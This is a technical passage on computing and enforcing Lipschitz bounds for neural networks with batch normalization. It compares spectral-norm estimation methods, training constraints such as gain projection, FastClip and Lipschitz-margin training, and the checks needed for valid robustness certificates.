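The program only has to run $f$ and compute a gradient. For a convolution with batch normalization, $f$ applies one layer after the other, so the program can compute the joint norm without the folded weights or a separate formula for the transpose. Gouk and colleagues instead use a transposed convolution, and their method also accounts for the layer's actual padding and stride.

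When power iteration is run on a batch normalization layer alone, it can get stuck on one coordinate. Suppose the scale factors are 4 and 2. Each step multiplies the first coordinate by 16 and the second by 4, so the second shrinks fourfold relative to the first. After about 75 steps, single-precision arithmetic rounds the second coordinate to zero, and multiplying by a diagonal matrix can't make it nonzero again. If training then raises the second scale factor to 8, the estimate stays at 4. Including a convolution that mixes channels would normally make the lost coordinate nonzero again. But a depthwise convolution treats each channel separately, so the vector can still get stuck on one channel when power iteration is run on the convolution and batch normalization together. The small perturbation that Tsuzuku and colleagues add at every step prevents this in both cases.

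PowerQR, the algorithm of Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, finds several of the largest singular values at once. It starts with a matrix $X$ whose columns are trial vectors and repeats three operations:

1. Compute the gradient of $\tfrac12\|f(X)-f(0)\|^2$. Subtracting $f(0)$ removes the biases, so $f$ can be any chain of affine layers.
2. Add $\mu X$ to the gradient, where $\mu$ is a fixed shift, set to 1 by default.
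3. Replace $X$ by an orthonormal basis from a QR decomposition, which writes a matrix as an orthonormal matrix times a triangular one.

The diagonal of the triangular matrix approaches the squared singular values plus $\mu$. With one column, PowerQR is power iteration with a shift. In exact arithmetic, a positive shift slows convergence to the largest singular value. If the two largest squared singular values are 4 and 1, the error in the vector's direction shrinks by a factor of 4 per step without a shift, but only by a factor of 2.5 with a shift of 1. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues nevertheless credit the shift with making the method faster and more stable. PowerQR's advantage is that it handles several vectors together, which took less time in their tests than finding the singular values one by one.

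### Upper bounds for a certificate

Power iteration and PowerQR both approach the spectral norm from below, because a matrix cannot stretch a unit vector by more than its spectral norm. For $M=\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$ and a start at $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, the successive estimates are 1.581, 1.955 and 1.997, while the true norm is 2. Gouk and colleagues acknowledge that their method underestimates the norm until it converges. This is acceptable for regularization, but a certificate needs a proven upper bound.

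Small errors in the layers' spectral norms matter because the product bound multiplies them. In *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023) measured the error of power iteration on 100 random matrices of size 2000 by 1000. Its estimates were on average 3.3% too low after 10 steps, and the average error was still 0.14% after 100. A 3.3% underestimate in each of 20 layers would make the product about half its true value and the certified radius nearly twice as large as the product bound supports.

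Tsuzuku and colleagues derive an upper bound from the progress of the iteration itself. Let $\rho_k$ be the estimate of the squared norm at step $k$, $n$ the number of inputs to the layer, and $\Delta_k=n(\rho_k-\rho_{k-1})$. Their Theorem 2 states that

$$\|M\|_2^2 \;\le\; \rho_k+\frac{\Delta_k+\sqrt{\Delta_k(4\rho_k+\Delta_k)}}{2}$$

with probability greater than $1-\sqrt{2/\pi}$, for a start vector with random Gaussian entries. That probability is only about 0.2. Taking the largest bound from 128 independent starts reduces the chance of failure to less than $10^{-12}$.

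Because of the factor $n$, large layers need a very small last change for the bound to be tight. With 65,536 inputs and an estimate near 1, a last change of $10^{-6}$ leaves the upper bound on the norm about 14% above the estimate. A change of $10^{-8}$ reduces the gap to 1.3%, but single precision cannot represent a change that small in a number near 1, so the computation needs double precision.

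Gram iteration, the method of Delattre and colleagues, approaches the norm from above and involves no chance. It starts with $G^{(1)}=M$ and repeats

$$G^{(t+1)}=G^{(t)\top}G^{(t)} .$$

Each step squares all the singular values. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries, is at least as large as the spectral norm for every matrix. Undoing the squaring therefore gives

$$\|M\|_2 \;\le\; \|G^{(t)}\|_F^{\,2^{1-t}}$$

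at every step. For $\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$ the bounds are 2.236, 2.031 and 2.001. Repeated squaring makes the largest singular value dominate the sum very quickly. On the random matrices, 10 steps left an error of less than one part in 100,000, always on the safe side, and took 1.8 milliseconds, against 1.1 for 10 steps of power iteration. A program has to rescale the matrix at each step to avoid overflow and undo the rescaling at the end. Without that last operation, the result is no longer a bound.

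Unlike power iteration, Gram iteration requires the matrix itself. For a fully connected layer, an auditor can compute $DW$ directly. For a convolution, Delattre and colleagues assume a stride of 1 and circular padding, which continues the image from its opposite edge. A Fourier transform then splits the large matrix into smaller ones, one per spatial frequency, each with one row per output channel and one column per input channel. The norm of the convolution is the largest norm among them. Folding only multiplies row $k$ of each small matrix by $s_k$, so the method applies to the joint layer without change.

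But most networks use zero padding, for which the circular value is not a guaranteed bound. For one 3-by-3 convolution in a pretrained ResNet-18, Delattre and colleagues list a circular value of 4.39 and a reference value of 4.41, which they obtained from 100 steps of power iteration with zero padding. Power iteration cannot overestimate the norm, so the norm with zero padding is at least 4.41, and 4.39 is too low for a certificate. They nevertheless describe their bounds for this network as always above the reference. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues found on random filters that the circular approximation becomes less accurate as the number of channels or the filter size grows.

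*Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen, 2024) closes this gap by convolving the filter bank with itself instead of squaring the large matrix. After each step, the largest sum of absolute weights belonging to one input channel gives an upper bound on the second power of the norm, then the fourth, then the eighth, and so on. For the single filter $(1,1,-1)$, the sum of absolute weights gives a bound of 3. One step produces $(-1,0,3,0,-1)$, whose absolute sum is 5, so the bound falls to $\sqrt5\approx2.24$, the exact limit of the norm as the signal grows longer. The filters widen at each step, from 3 positions to 5, 9 and 17, but their width does not depend on the image size.

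This procedure can take the folded filter bank as input, with filter $k$ already multiplied by $s_k$. The method assumes a stride of 1, but its bound also holds for larger strides, because they only discard some of the stride-1 outputs. The bound may then be loose.

The tightness of each layer's bound strongly affects the bound for the whole network. For the pretrained ResNet-18, Delattre and colleagues found that Gram iteration gave a network bound 1.47 times as large as the one from 100 steps of power iteration. A looser approximation based on power iteration gave a bound 88 times as large, and a closed formula gave one $3\times10^{10}$ times as large. They also remark that researchers rarely include the constant of batch normalization in the global constant of a network. A product that omits it does not bound the network in use, however precise the norms of the convolutions are.

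### Rescaling between layers

Folding avoids the looseness that comes from bounding an affine layer and its batch normalization separately, but multiplying the norms of successive folded layers can still give a loose bound. For example, suppose the first folded layer is $A=\mathrm{diag}(1,\,0.01)$ and the second is $B=\mathrm{diag}(0.01,\,1)$, with a ReLU between them. Each has norm 1, so the product bound is 1, although the network shrinks every input by a factor of at least 100.

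Rescaling removes this error. Multiplying the second output of $A$ by 100 and dividing the second column of $B$ by 100 leaves the function unchanged, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(cx) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ for $c > 0$. The matrices become $\mathrm{diag}(1,1)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(0.01,\,0.01)$, and the product bound falls to 0.01, which is the true Lipschitz constant.

Batch normalization makes it easy to change the product bound without changing the network's outputs, by multiplying a channel's gain and shift by any positive number and dividing the corresponding column of the next layer by the same number. Two copies of the same classifier can therefore receive different certificates solely because their parameters are scaled differently. Lipschitz constants computed separately for each layer also change with this scaling, and the size of a gain alone indicates little about the network's sensitivity.

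Every positive diagonal matrix $R$ gives a valid bound $\|RA\|_2\,\|BR^{-1}\|_2$, where $A$ now includes the folded batch normalization. An auditor can try several and keep the smallest. One simple choice makes each row of $RA$ as long as the matching column of $BR^{-1}$:

$$r_k=\sqrt{\frac{\|\text{column } k \text{ of } B\|}{\|\text{row } k \text{ of } A\|}} .$$

In the example this gives factors of 0.1 and 10, and again a product of 0.01. The rule does not always find the best $R$. With $E=R^2$, the best one solves

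$$\min_{E,\,\alpha}\ \alpha \quad\text{subject to}\quad A^\top E A \preceq \alpha I,\qquad B^\top B\preceq E,$$

where $X\preceq Y$ means that $Y-X$ has no negative eigenvalues. The resulting bound is $\sqrt\alpha$. This is a semidefinite program, so its cost limits it to layers of modest size. In a convolutional network, each channel has one factor for all positions.

Rescaling cannot cross the addition in a residual network unless it applies to the shortcut as well. Nor can it remove all the slack in a plain chain. Consider

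$$A=\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\tfrac12\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first layer produces two equal numbers, the ReLU keeps them equal, and the second layer subtracts one from the other. The output is always zero, so the true Lipschitz constant is 0. The product bound with factors $r_1$ and $r_2$ is

$$\tfrac12\sqrt{(r_1^2+r_2^2)\left(r_1^{-2}+r_2^{-2}\right)}\;\ge\;1 ,$$

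so no rescaling lowers it below 1. The direction that $B$ ignores is not one of the coordinate axes, and a diagonal matrix can only adjust the axes.

### Batch normalization in verification tools

Some verification tools accept batch normalization without folding. According to the documentation of auto_LiRPA, a library for computing bounds on neural network outputs, the user writes only the ordinary forward computation, and the library traverses it to derive bounds for any intermediate result. The sample CIFAR-10 models in its *Examples* include ResNet-18 and a seven-layer convolutional network with batch normalization. TorchLean's *CROWN Operator Index*, part of a library for the Lean proof assistant, lists batch normalization among the operations that have their own rule for propagating bounds.

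Both tools mainly use linear relaxation and do not multiply Lipschitz constants. Linear relaxation bounds each ReLU between two linear functions and carries linear bounds on the scores back to the input. Batch normalization is already affine at inference, so it needs no relaxation. The tool multiplies the coefficient of channel $k$ by $s_k$ and adds the offset, with no loss of precision.

Folding does not tighten interval or linear-relaxation bounds, because these methods keep a separate value for each channel. In interval bound propagation, which auto_LiRPA also supports, an affine layer turns input intervals of half-width $r_i$ into an output interval of half-width $\sum_i|w_{ki}|\,r_i$, and batch normalization multiplies that by $|s_k|$. The folded layer gives the same half-width, $\sum_i|s_k w_{ki}|\,r_i$. Folding helps the product bound because that bound reduces each layer to a single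 number and does not record which channel was large.

The exported file must contain the network in inference mode. In ONNX, a common file format for neural networks, *BatchNormalization* runs in inference mode by default and takes the estimated mean and variance as inputs. If the training flag is set, the operation normalizes with batch statistics instead, and the folded weights no longer match the network.

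## Training with batch normalization under a Lipschitz constraint

Ordinary training produces product bounds far too large for useful certificates, so researchers constrain or penalize the layers' Lipschitz constants during training. The simplest method constrains only the weights, but batch normalization can undo this constraint.

### Why constraining the weights is not enough

Suppose an affine layer computes $z=Wx+b$ and batch normalization follows. Multiplying $W$ and $b$ by a positive number $a$ multiplies every output by $a$, the batch mean by $a$ and the batch variance by $a^2$. In training mode, the output of channel $k$ becomes

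$$\gamma_k\,\frac{a z_k-a\mu_k}{\sqrt{a^2\sigma_k^2+\varepsilon}}+\beta_k=\gamma_k\,\frac{z_k-\mu_k}{\sqrt{\sigma_k^2+\varepsilon/a^2}}+\beta_k .$$

The factor $a$ remains only in the term $\varepsilon/a^2$, so the output does not change as long as that term is negligible beside the variance. If a constraint scales a weight matrix down from spectral norm 10 to 1, the scale factors rise tenfold and the folded layer keeps its old norm. Each channel has its own variance, so batch normalization also cancels positive factors that differ from row to row of $W$.

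Epsilon prevents the cancellation only when the weights are very small. With a variance of 1 and an epsilon of $10^{-5}$, dividing the weights by 100 shrinks the normalized signal by less than 5%, and dividing them by 1,000 shrinks it by about 70%.

At inference, the running variance replaces the batch variance. It lags changes in the weights by some training steps, and once it catches up, the scale factors have grown in proportion. The final linear layer usually has no batch normalization after it, so constraining its weights does limit the function.

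Smaller weights affect training. Since the function is the same at $W$ and $aW$, the gradient at $aW$ is $1/a$ times the gradient at $W$. Halving the weights doubles the gradient, so a step of gradient descent becomes four times as large relative to the weights. Gouk and colleagues cite van Laarhoven's finding that weight decay gives no regularization benefit with batch normalization, although it changes the effective learning rate.

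### Methods that ignore batch normalization

Several early methods constrain only the weights. Parseval networks, from Cisse and colleagues (2017), keep the weight matrices nearly orthonormal, so that all their singular values are close to 1. Yoshida and Miyato's spectral norm regularization penalizes the sum of the layers' spectral norms. Spectral normalization, from Miyato and colleagues, divides each weight matrix by an estimate of its spectral norm. Tsuzuku and colleagues point out that the first two methods ignored batch normalization's effect on the Lipschitz constant, even though the experiments for both used batch normalization.

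In a Parseval network this omission removes all control over the joint norm. If the rows of $W$ are exactly orthonormal, then $WW^\top=I$, and with $D$ as the diagonal matrix of scale factors

$$\|DW\|_2^2=\|D\,WW^\top D\|_2=\|D^2\|_2=\max_k s_k^2 .$$

The joint norm therefore equals the Lipschitz constant of batch normalization, the one quantity the method leaves free.

These methods take little computation and barely restrict training, so the networks usually keep their accuracy. An auditor can still certify such a network by computing the joint norms afterwards, but the training does not keep those norms small.

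### The compensation effect

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues observed the cancellation in trained networks and called it compensation. They trained a small network with one convolution, batch normalization and one fully connected layer on the MNIST handwritten digits, while clipping the convolution's spectral norm to various values. When they clipped it to a lower value, the norm of the batch normalization layer rose, and the joint norm fell only slightly.

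The slight fall is possible because their method, FastClip, does more than divide the matrix by a number. It finds the largest singular value $\sigma_1$, with singular vectors $u_1$ and $v_1$, and if $\sigma_1$ exceeds the target $\tau$ it subtracts $(\sigma_1-\tau)\,u_1v_1^\top$ from the matrix. This lowers one singular value to the target and leaves the others alone. Take

$$W=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}4&-1\\4&1\end{pmatrix},$$

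which has singular values 4 and 1 and rows of length 2.92. If the inputs have identity covariance, the gains are 1 and epsilon is negligible, batch normalization divides each row by its length, so the joint norm is $4/2.92=1.37$. Dividing $W$ by 4 leaves this value unchanged. Clipping the larger singular value to 1 produces a matrix with orthonormal rows, and the joint norm falls to 1. The clipping has cut the norm of the weights by 75% but the joint norm by only 27%, because the scale factors have risen from 0.34 to 1.

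A larger experiment tested what this means for robustness. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks with every convolutional and fully connected layer clipped to 1, once with batch normalization and once without it. Each residual block halved the sum of its shortcut and inner branch, so a block had a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 if its inner branch did. They then measured accuracy on the test images and under two attacks, a 50-step projected gradient attack (PGD) and the Carlini–Wagner attack. For FastClip the results were:

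| Data | Network | Test accuracy | Under PGD | Under Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | unclipped, with batch normalization | 94.77% | 22.15% | 13.85% |
| CIFAR-10 | clipped, with batch normalization | 95.28% | 24.48% | 24.31% |
| CIFAR-10 | clipped, without batch normalization | 92.08% | 41.37% | 56.28% |
| MNIST | unclipped, with batch normalization | 99.37% | 15.30% | 77.46% |
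| MNIST | clipped, with batch normalization | 99.41% | 47.90% | 90.21% |
| MNIST | clipped, without batch normalization | 99.31% | 78.50% | 95.35% |

On CIFAR-10, clipping the weights while leaving batch normalization free raised accuracy under PGD by only 2 points. Removing batch normalization raised it by another 17 points and lowered test accuracy by about 3 points. These results agree with the measured norms, since several joint norms in the clipped network were far above 1. However, the comparison does not include an unclipped network without batch normalization, so part of the improvement may come from removing the layer itself rather than from the constraint taking effect.

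Removing batch normalization worked much less well with other clipping methods. Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 89.98% to 19.80% with the method of Gouk and colleagues, and from 93.17% to 39.35% with that of Delattre and colleagues. For Deep Layer Aggregation (DLA), a more complex image classifier, accuracy without batch normalization stayed near random guessing under every clipping method, at least with the default training settings. For such networks, the practical choice is to keep batch normalization and control its scale factors.

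### Projecting the gains

Gouk and colleagues limit the scale factors directly. After each gradient step their method computes the Lipschitz constant of every layer and compares it with a chosen limit $\lambda$. If a batch normalization layer exceeds the limit, the method shrinks all its gains by the same factor:

$$\gamma \leftarrow \frac{\gamma}{\max\!\big(1,\ \max_k|s_k|/\lambda\big)} .$$

The scale factors in this formula use a moving average of the variance, because the variance of a single batch is noisy. The same kind of projection limits the weight matrices. With $d$ layers in a chain, the network's Lipschitz constant is then at most $\lambda^d$, provided the estimated norms are accurate. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues report that Senderovich and colleagues (2022) and Delattre and colleagues (2023) adopted this treatment of batch normalization.

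Projecting the gains requires only a maximum over stored numbers and gives each layer an explicit limit on its Lipschitz constant. However, one channel with an extreme scale factor causes all the others to shrink. If 63 channels have a scale factor of 1 and one has 30, projecting to a limit of 1 reduces the 63 channels to 1/30. Capping each gain separately, at $\lambda\sqrt{\hat\sigma_k^2+\varepsilon}$, would give the layer the same Lipschitz constant without changing those 63 channels.

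Gouk and colleagues designed the constraint to improve accuracy on new data, and it did. On CIFAR-10, a VGG19 network reached 90.45% with batch normalization alone, 88.98% with the Euclidean constraint alone and 93.25% with both. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 64.17%, 57.51% and 70.19%. They tuned $\lambda$ for accuracy on held-out images, and a value chosen this way may not give a useful certificate. Even a limit of 2 per layer allows the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants to reach about one million over 20 layers.

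Networks are much harder to train under a limit of 1. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues clipped the batch normalization layers of a ResNet-18 to 1 by gain projection and constrained the convolutions in different ways. Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 27.33% with Gouk and colleagues' convolution method, 30.44% with Delattre and colleagues', 69.27% with Senderovich and colleagues', 85.91% with spectral normalization and 90.59% with FastClip.

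The networks with these accuracies do not all have the same Lipschitz bound. Spectral normalization measures a convolution's norm as the norm of a small matrix made by reshaping its filters, but Tsuzuku and colleagues prove that the true norm can be larger. Some of its higher accuracy may therefore come from a weaker constraint. FastClip kept the convolutions' norms closest to 1 among the methods compared, but still lost about 4 points of accuracy relative to an unclipped network.

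A likely reason is that a limit of 1 stops batch normalization from restoring the size of the signal. If a convolution shrinks a channel to a variance of 0.01, an ordinary batch normalization layer with gain 1 multiplies the channel's values by 10. Under the limit, the layer can't enlarge them. The next convolution receives the smaller signal and may shrink it further, so the reduction accumulates with depth.

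### Penalizing the bound used at inference

Lipschitz-margin training, the method of Tsuzuku and colleagues, trains the network for a target radius $r_0$ chosen by the user, without setting a limit for individual layers. An image has a certified radius of at least $r_0$ if the score of its true class exceeds every other score by $\sqrt2\,L\,r_0$, where $L$ is the product bound. The method therefore adds $\sqrt2\,L\,r_0$ to every score except that of the true class before computing the usual loss. Suppose the true class scores 5, its closest rival scores 3, $L$ is 10 and $r_0$ is 0.1. The rival's score becomes 4.41, so the loss is based on a lead of 0.59 instead of 2. Gradient descent can increase this lead by raising the original margin or lowering $L$.

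If training penalized only the Lipschitz constant, a network could lower the penalty by scaling down its scores. This scaling shrinks the margin along with the Lipschitz bound, so it does not improve certified robustness.

Batch normalization has no fixed Lipschitz constant during training because the batch variance changes from step to step. Tsuzuku and colleagues therefore compute $L$ from the running variance, exactly as at inference, and they found that this regularized the network effectively. In residual blocks, they use the joint norm of each convolution and its batch normalization. Scaling down the weights lowers this norm only temporarily, because the running variance then falls too and the norm returns to its old value. One step of power iteration per training step keeps the estimate current and takes about as much computation as adding one image to the batch.

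Two adjustments make training more stable. The target radius starts small and rises linearly over the first five epochs (passes through the training data). The amount added to the rival scores never exceeds the image's current margin and is zero for a misclassified image, so the addition cannot push a rival's score above the true class's score, though it can make them equal.

The method also tightens the product bound. In a small convolutional network without batch normalization, it reduced the estimated ratio of the bound to the largest observed gradient from 39.9 to 1.42 and raised the median certified radius from 0.012 to 1.02.

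The test with batch normalization used a larger network, a wide residual network with 16 layers, on the SVHN photographs of house numbers. Tsuzuku and colleagues compared their method, with a target radius of 0.01, against three others. The figures show accuracy on unaltered images and under a Carlini–Wagner attack with perturbations of three sizes:

| Images | Lipschitz-margin training | Weight decay | Spectral norm regularization | Parseval network |
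|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.38% | 98.31% | 98.27% | 98.30% |
| Attacked, size 0.2 | 86.90% | 72.38% | 73.66% | 71.35% |
| Attacked, size 0.5 | 55.11% | 20.98% | 20.35% | 17.92% |
| Attacked, size 1.0 | 17.69% | 2.02% | 1.39% | 0.94% |

The Parseval network and the one with spectral norm regularization did no better overall than the one with weight decay, as expected from the cancellation. But batch normalization may not account for all of the advantage of Lipschitz-margin training, which also enlarges the margins. Tsuzuku and colleagues mention both differences, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

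More than half of the test images had a certified radius above 0.029. A perturbation of that length could change about 54 colour values by one step each on the usual 256-level scale. The certified radii were much smaller than the perturbations in the table. The accuracies under attack are not guarantees, because the attack ran for 100 iterations without random restarts and a stronger one might have fooled the network more often.

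In a second version of the network, Tsuzuku and colleagues replaced the 1-by-1 convolutions of stride 2 with 2-by-2 average pooling followed by an ordinary 1-by-1 convolution. Averaging over separate 2-by-2 blocks has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2, which lowers the bound along those paths. With a target radius of 0.1, the median certified radius rose above 0.08, but accuracy fell to 86%. To the researchers' knowledge in 2018, these were the best certificates for a network of this size.

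Lipschitz-margin training lets the network distribute its Lipschitz constant among the layers and works with any layer that has a differentiable bound. It does not guarantee a particular constant at the end of training, so the certified radii must be measured afterward. If the target radius is too large, the network can do no better than give the same scores for every image.

### Clipping the convolution and batch normalization together

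Limiting the convolution and batch normalization layers separately can constrain their joint map more than necessary, so Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues extended FastClip to limit the two together. They also argue that batch normalization exists to control the convolution before it, so the two should share a single limit. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025) repeats this argument in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*.

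The original FastClip updates its estimate of the largest singular value with one PowerQR iteration per training step and clips every 100 steps. The joint version still clips each convolution's largest singular value to 1, but every 500 steps it also clips the affine map formed by the convolution and its batch normalization. It uses smaller corrections, which keep the procedure stable but make the joint norms approach 1 more slowly.

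A joint correction must also change the gains to have a lasting effect. If it changed only the convolution's weights, the running variance would adapt. For inputs with identity covariance and negligible epsilon, each folded row would then return to length $|\gamma_k|$, so no choice of weights could keep the joint norm below the largest $|\gamma_k|$.

The table compares separate and joint clipping on CIFAR-10, with FastClip constraining the convolutions in all four networks:

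| Network | Clipping of batch normalization | Test accuracy | Under PGD | Under Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | separate | 90.59% | 25.97% | 41.50% |
| ResNet-18 | joint | 94.63% | 25.02% | 33.77% |
| DLA | separate | 89.27% | 23.40% | 39.16% |
| DLA | joint | 95.02% | 25.93% | 28.16% |

Joint clipping recovered 4 to 6 points of test accuracy. Accuracy under PGD changed little, and accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack was 8 to 11 points lower than with separate clipping. Compared with a ResNet-18 whose batch normalization was unconstrained, joint clipping raised accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack from 24.31% to 33.77%, still well below the 56.28% reached without the layer. These experiments support joint clipping for keeping accuracy under a constraint. However, they measure robustness by attacks, and a certificate that assumes a joint norm of 1 isn't justified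 while the norm is still approaching that value.

The remaining inaccuracy affected the design of later experiments. *LOTOS* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran, 2024) studies ensembles, which are groups of networks that classify an image together. It reports that lowering the Lipschitz constant made each network more robust but also made adversarial examples for one network more likely to fool the others. The paper's method, also called LOTOS, counters this by making corresponding layers of different networks amplify different directions.

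Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues needed networks whose Lipschitz constant they could control reliably, so that they could measure its effect. They described joint clipping as approximate and ran experiments both with and without batch normalization. For ensembles of three ResNet-18 networks with batch normalization, LOTOS raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack from 35.2% to 36.3% compared with clipping alone. The difference was larger without batch normalization. They attributed the smaller difference with batch normalization to less accurate clipping, which also makes the singular vectors that LOTOS relies on less accurate. Removing batch normalization limited the choice of networks, since DLA could not train without it.

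### Building the limit into the layer

A batch normalization layer can also keep its Lipschitz constant within a limit $g$ as part of its own computation. Whenever the largest $|s_k|$ exceeds $g$, the layer multiplies all its scale factors by $g/\max_k|s_k|$. This rescaling is part of the function that gradient descent optimizes, unlike a projection after the gradient step, and the network can learn a separate $g$ for each layer.

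*Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* uses Lipschitz-constrained batch normalization. The network's convolutional and fully connected layers have spectral norm 1 by construction, so the batch normalization layers and activation functions determine the bound on its Lipschitz constant. The method penalizes the permitted Lipschitz constants during training. The goal is to reduce curvature, the rate at which the network's gradient changes, rather than to certify robustness.

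The penalty sums one term per batch normalization layer rather than multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants, because the product grows exponentially with depth. With 20 layers and a constant of 10 in each, the derivative of the product with respect to any one constant is $10^{19}$, which would overwhelm the rest of the loss. With a sum, the derivative for one layer does not depend on the others. Limiting the sum also limits the product, since $K$ positive numbers with average $m$ have a product of at most $m^K$, although this bound is weak when $m$ is above 1.

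The formula for the constant in this work omits the gains, so a certificate should use the actual largest scale factor. The built-in limit also shares the main drawback of gain projection, which is that one extreme channel makes the layer shrink all its channels.

### Checks before issuing a certificate

Whatever the training method, the certificate has to apply to the network that will run, so the first step is to freeze the running statistics by switching every batch normalization layer to inference mode. In common software, passing data through the network in training mode updates these statistics even if the weights don't change. Suppose this lowers one running variance from $10^{-4}$ to $5\times10^{-5}$. With a gain of 1 and an epsilon of $10^{-5}$, the scale factor rises from 95 to 129. If that channel determines the layer's norm, a certified radius computed with the old variance is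 about 35% larger than one computed with the new variance.

The next step is to recompute the bound from the stored parameters of the frozen network. The power iteration estimates from training can be too low and may date from before the last weight update, so the final bound must use a proven upper bound on each joint norm. The certificate is valid even if the running statistics differ from the true mean and variance of the data, because the network uses the stored values. Inaccurate statistics may reduce accuracy, so certified accuracy must also be measured on the frozen network.

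Tsuzuku and colleagues note that the Lipschitz constant needs to be computed only once at inference, which is true only while the parameters and statistics stay fixed. Engineers sometimes re-estimate the statistics after averaging several sets of weights or when applying the network to data from a new source. This changes both the scores and the scale factors, so the margins and the bound must be recomputed.

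Re-estimation can also break a constraint that held at the end of training. Suppose that after gain projection a channel has a gain of 0.2 and a running variance of 0.04, which gives a scale factor of 1. If re-estimation lowers the variance to 0.01, the scale factor rises to 2, and the layer no longer meets a limit of 1.

The cancellation can return after training. If an engineer divides a convolution's weights and bias by 10 and keeps the old running statistics, the joint norm falls tenfold, but the network computes a different function and may lose accuracy. Re-estimating the statistics restores the accuracy by reducing the running variance a hundredfold. This raises the scale factors tenfold and returns the joint norm to its original value. A certificate computed after the division but before the re-estimation would overstate the radius of the restored network. A network that keeps updating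 its statistics while in use would need a new bound after every update.

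## Whether batch normalization makes a network more sensitive to its input

Three published results seem to disagree about whether batch normalization raises or lowers a network's Lipschitz constant, but they concern different functions. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) found in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* that it makes the training loss smoother. A proof by Than shows that normalization can shrink an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant exponentially in the number of normalization layers. Soleymani and colleagues prove in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* that the constant can grow exponentially with depth. None of these results directly describes a trained network in inference mode, which is what a certificate covers.

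At inference, every batch-normalized network computes the same function as some plain network with the scale factors folded into its weights. Conversely, an engineer can insert batch normalization into any plain network without changing its function, by setting each gain to $\sqrt{\hat\sigma_k^2+\varepsilon}$ and each shift to the running mean. The two architectures can therefore represent the same functions, with the same Lipschitz constants. Batch normalization can make a network more or less sensitive to its input only by changing which of these functions training finds.

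### Smoothness in the weights

Santurkar and colleagues studied how the training loss changes when the weights change, which is a separate property from sensitivity to the input. For a single unit that computes $wx$, the derivative with respect to the weight is $x$, and the derivative with respect to the input is $w$. If $x=1$ and $w=100$, increasing the weight by 1 raises the output by 1, while increasing the input by 1 raises it by 100.

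Their Theorem 4.1 compares two networks with identical weights, one of which has an extra batch normalization layer after a fully connected layer. Take one unit and a batch of $m$ inputs. Let $g$ be the gradient of the original network's loss with respect to the unit's $m$ activations, $\hat y$ the vector of normalized activations, and $\sigma$ their standard deviation in the batch. In the normalized network, the corresponding gradient $\hat g$ satisfies

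$$\|\hat g\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{\gamma^2}{\sigma^2}\left(\|g\|^2-\frac1m\langle \mathbf 1,g\rangle^2-\frac1m\langle \hat y,g\rangle^2\right).$$

The two subtracted terms arise because adding a constant to all $m$ activations, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves the normalized values unchanged. This invariance holds only with batch statistics. With running statistics, the layer multiplies each derivative by $\gamma/\sigma$ and subtracts nothing. The factor $\gamma/\sigma$ reduces the gradient only if the standard deviation exceeds the gain, which Santurkar and colleagues say is common in practice.

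They also measured the effect on a VGG network, a plain stack of convolutions, trained on CIFAR-10. At various points in training they moved the weights along the gradient and recorded how much the gradient changed. The change was far smaller with batch normalization, by close to two orders of magnitude early in training. In another experiment they added random noise with a shifting mean and variance after every batch normalization layer. The network still trained almost as well, which counts against Ioffe and Szegedy's explanation that the layer works by steadying the distribution of its outputs. These experiments help explain why training is faster, but they don't show how steep the trained network is as a function of its input.

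### An upper bound that shrinks when variances are large

Than's result concerns sensitivity to the input. It starts from the family of ReLU networks whose $K$ weight matrices have spectral norms of at most $s_1,\dots,s_K$. Theorem 6 states that for any numbers $a_k$ between 0 and $s_k$, the family contains a network whose Lipschitz constant is exactly $a_1a_2\cdots a_K$. With 20 layers and a limit of 2 on each norm, some network in the family has a constant of about one million.

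Theorem 9 then adds a normalization layer after each weight matrix, so the product bound also includes the Lipschitz constants of those layers. If each of these constants is 1/2, the 20 normalization layers cancel the factor of one million. Than assumes large variances to make the constants small and supports the assumption with measurements on a ten-layer ReLU network and a ResNet-18. In both networks, the variances began small and rose well above 1 in several layers.

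The same bound grows exponentially if the normalization layers have constants above 1. This can happen even when most channels have a large variance, because each layer's constant depends on a single channel.

The theorem compares an upper bound for normalized networks with the worst plain network under the same weight limits, rather than comparing two networks that training would produce. Batch normalization also cancels the scale of the weights before it, so part of the exponential reduction may only offset weights that would have been smaller in a plain network.

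### Two batches that normalization drives apart

Soleymani and colleagues treat an entire batch as a matrix $X$, with inputs as rows and features as columns. Each layer multiplies $X$ by an orthogonal matrix $W$, which preserves lengths, and then divides each column by its length. The main proof leaves out the activation function, mean subtraction and epsilon.

Theorem 2.3 states that for every width $k\ge2$ there are positive constants $C$ and $c$ such that, for every depth $m$, some choice of orthogonal weights gives a network $F_m$ with

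$$\mathrm{Lip}(F_m)\;\ge\;C\,e^{cm}.$$

The weight matrices cannot cause this growth, since each has spectral norm 1. The proof compares two nearby batches:

1. The first batch, $X_0$, has full rank, but only just: its smallest singular value is a tiny number $t$.
2. Setting that singular value to zero gives the second batch, $Y_0$. It is rank-deficient, which means that some column is a combination of the others. The distance between the two batches is exactly $t$.
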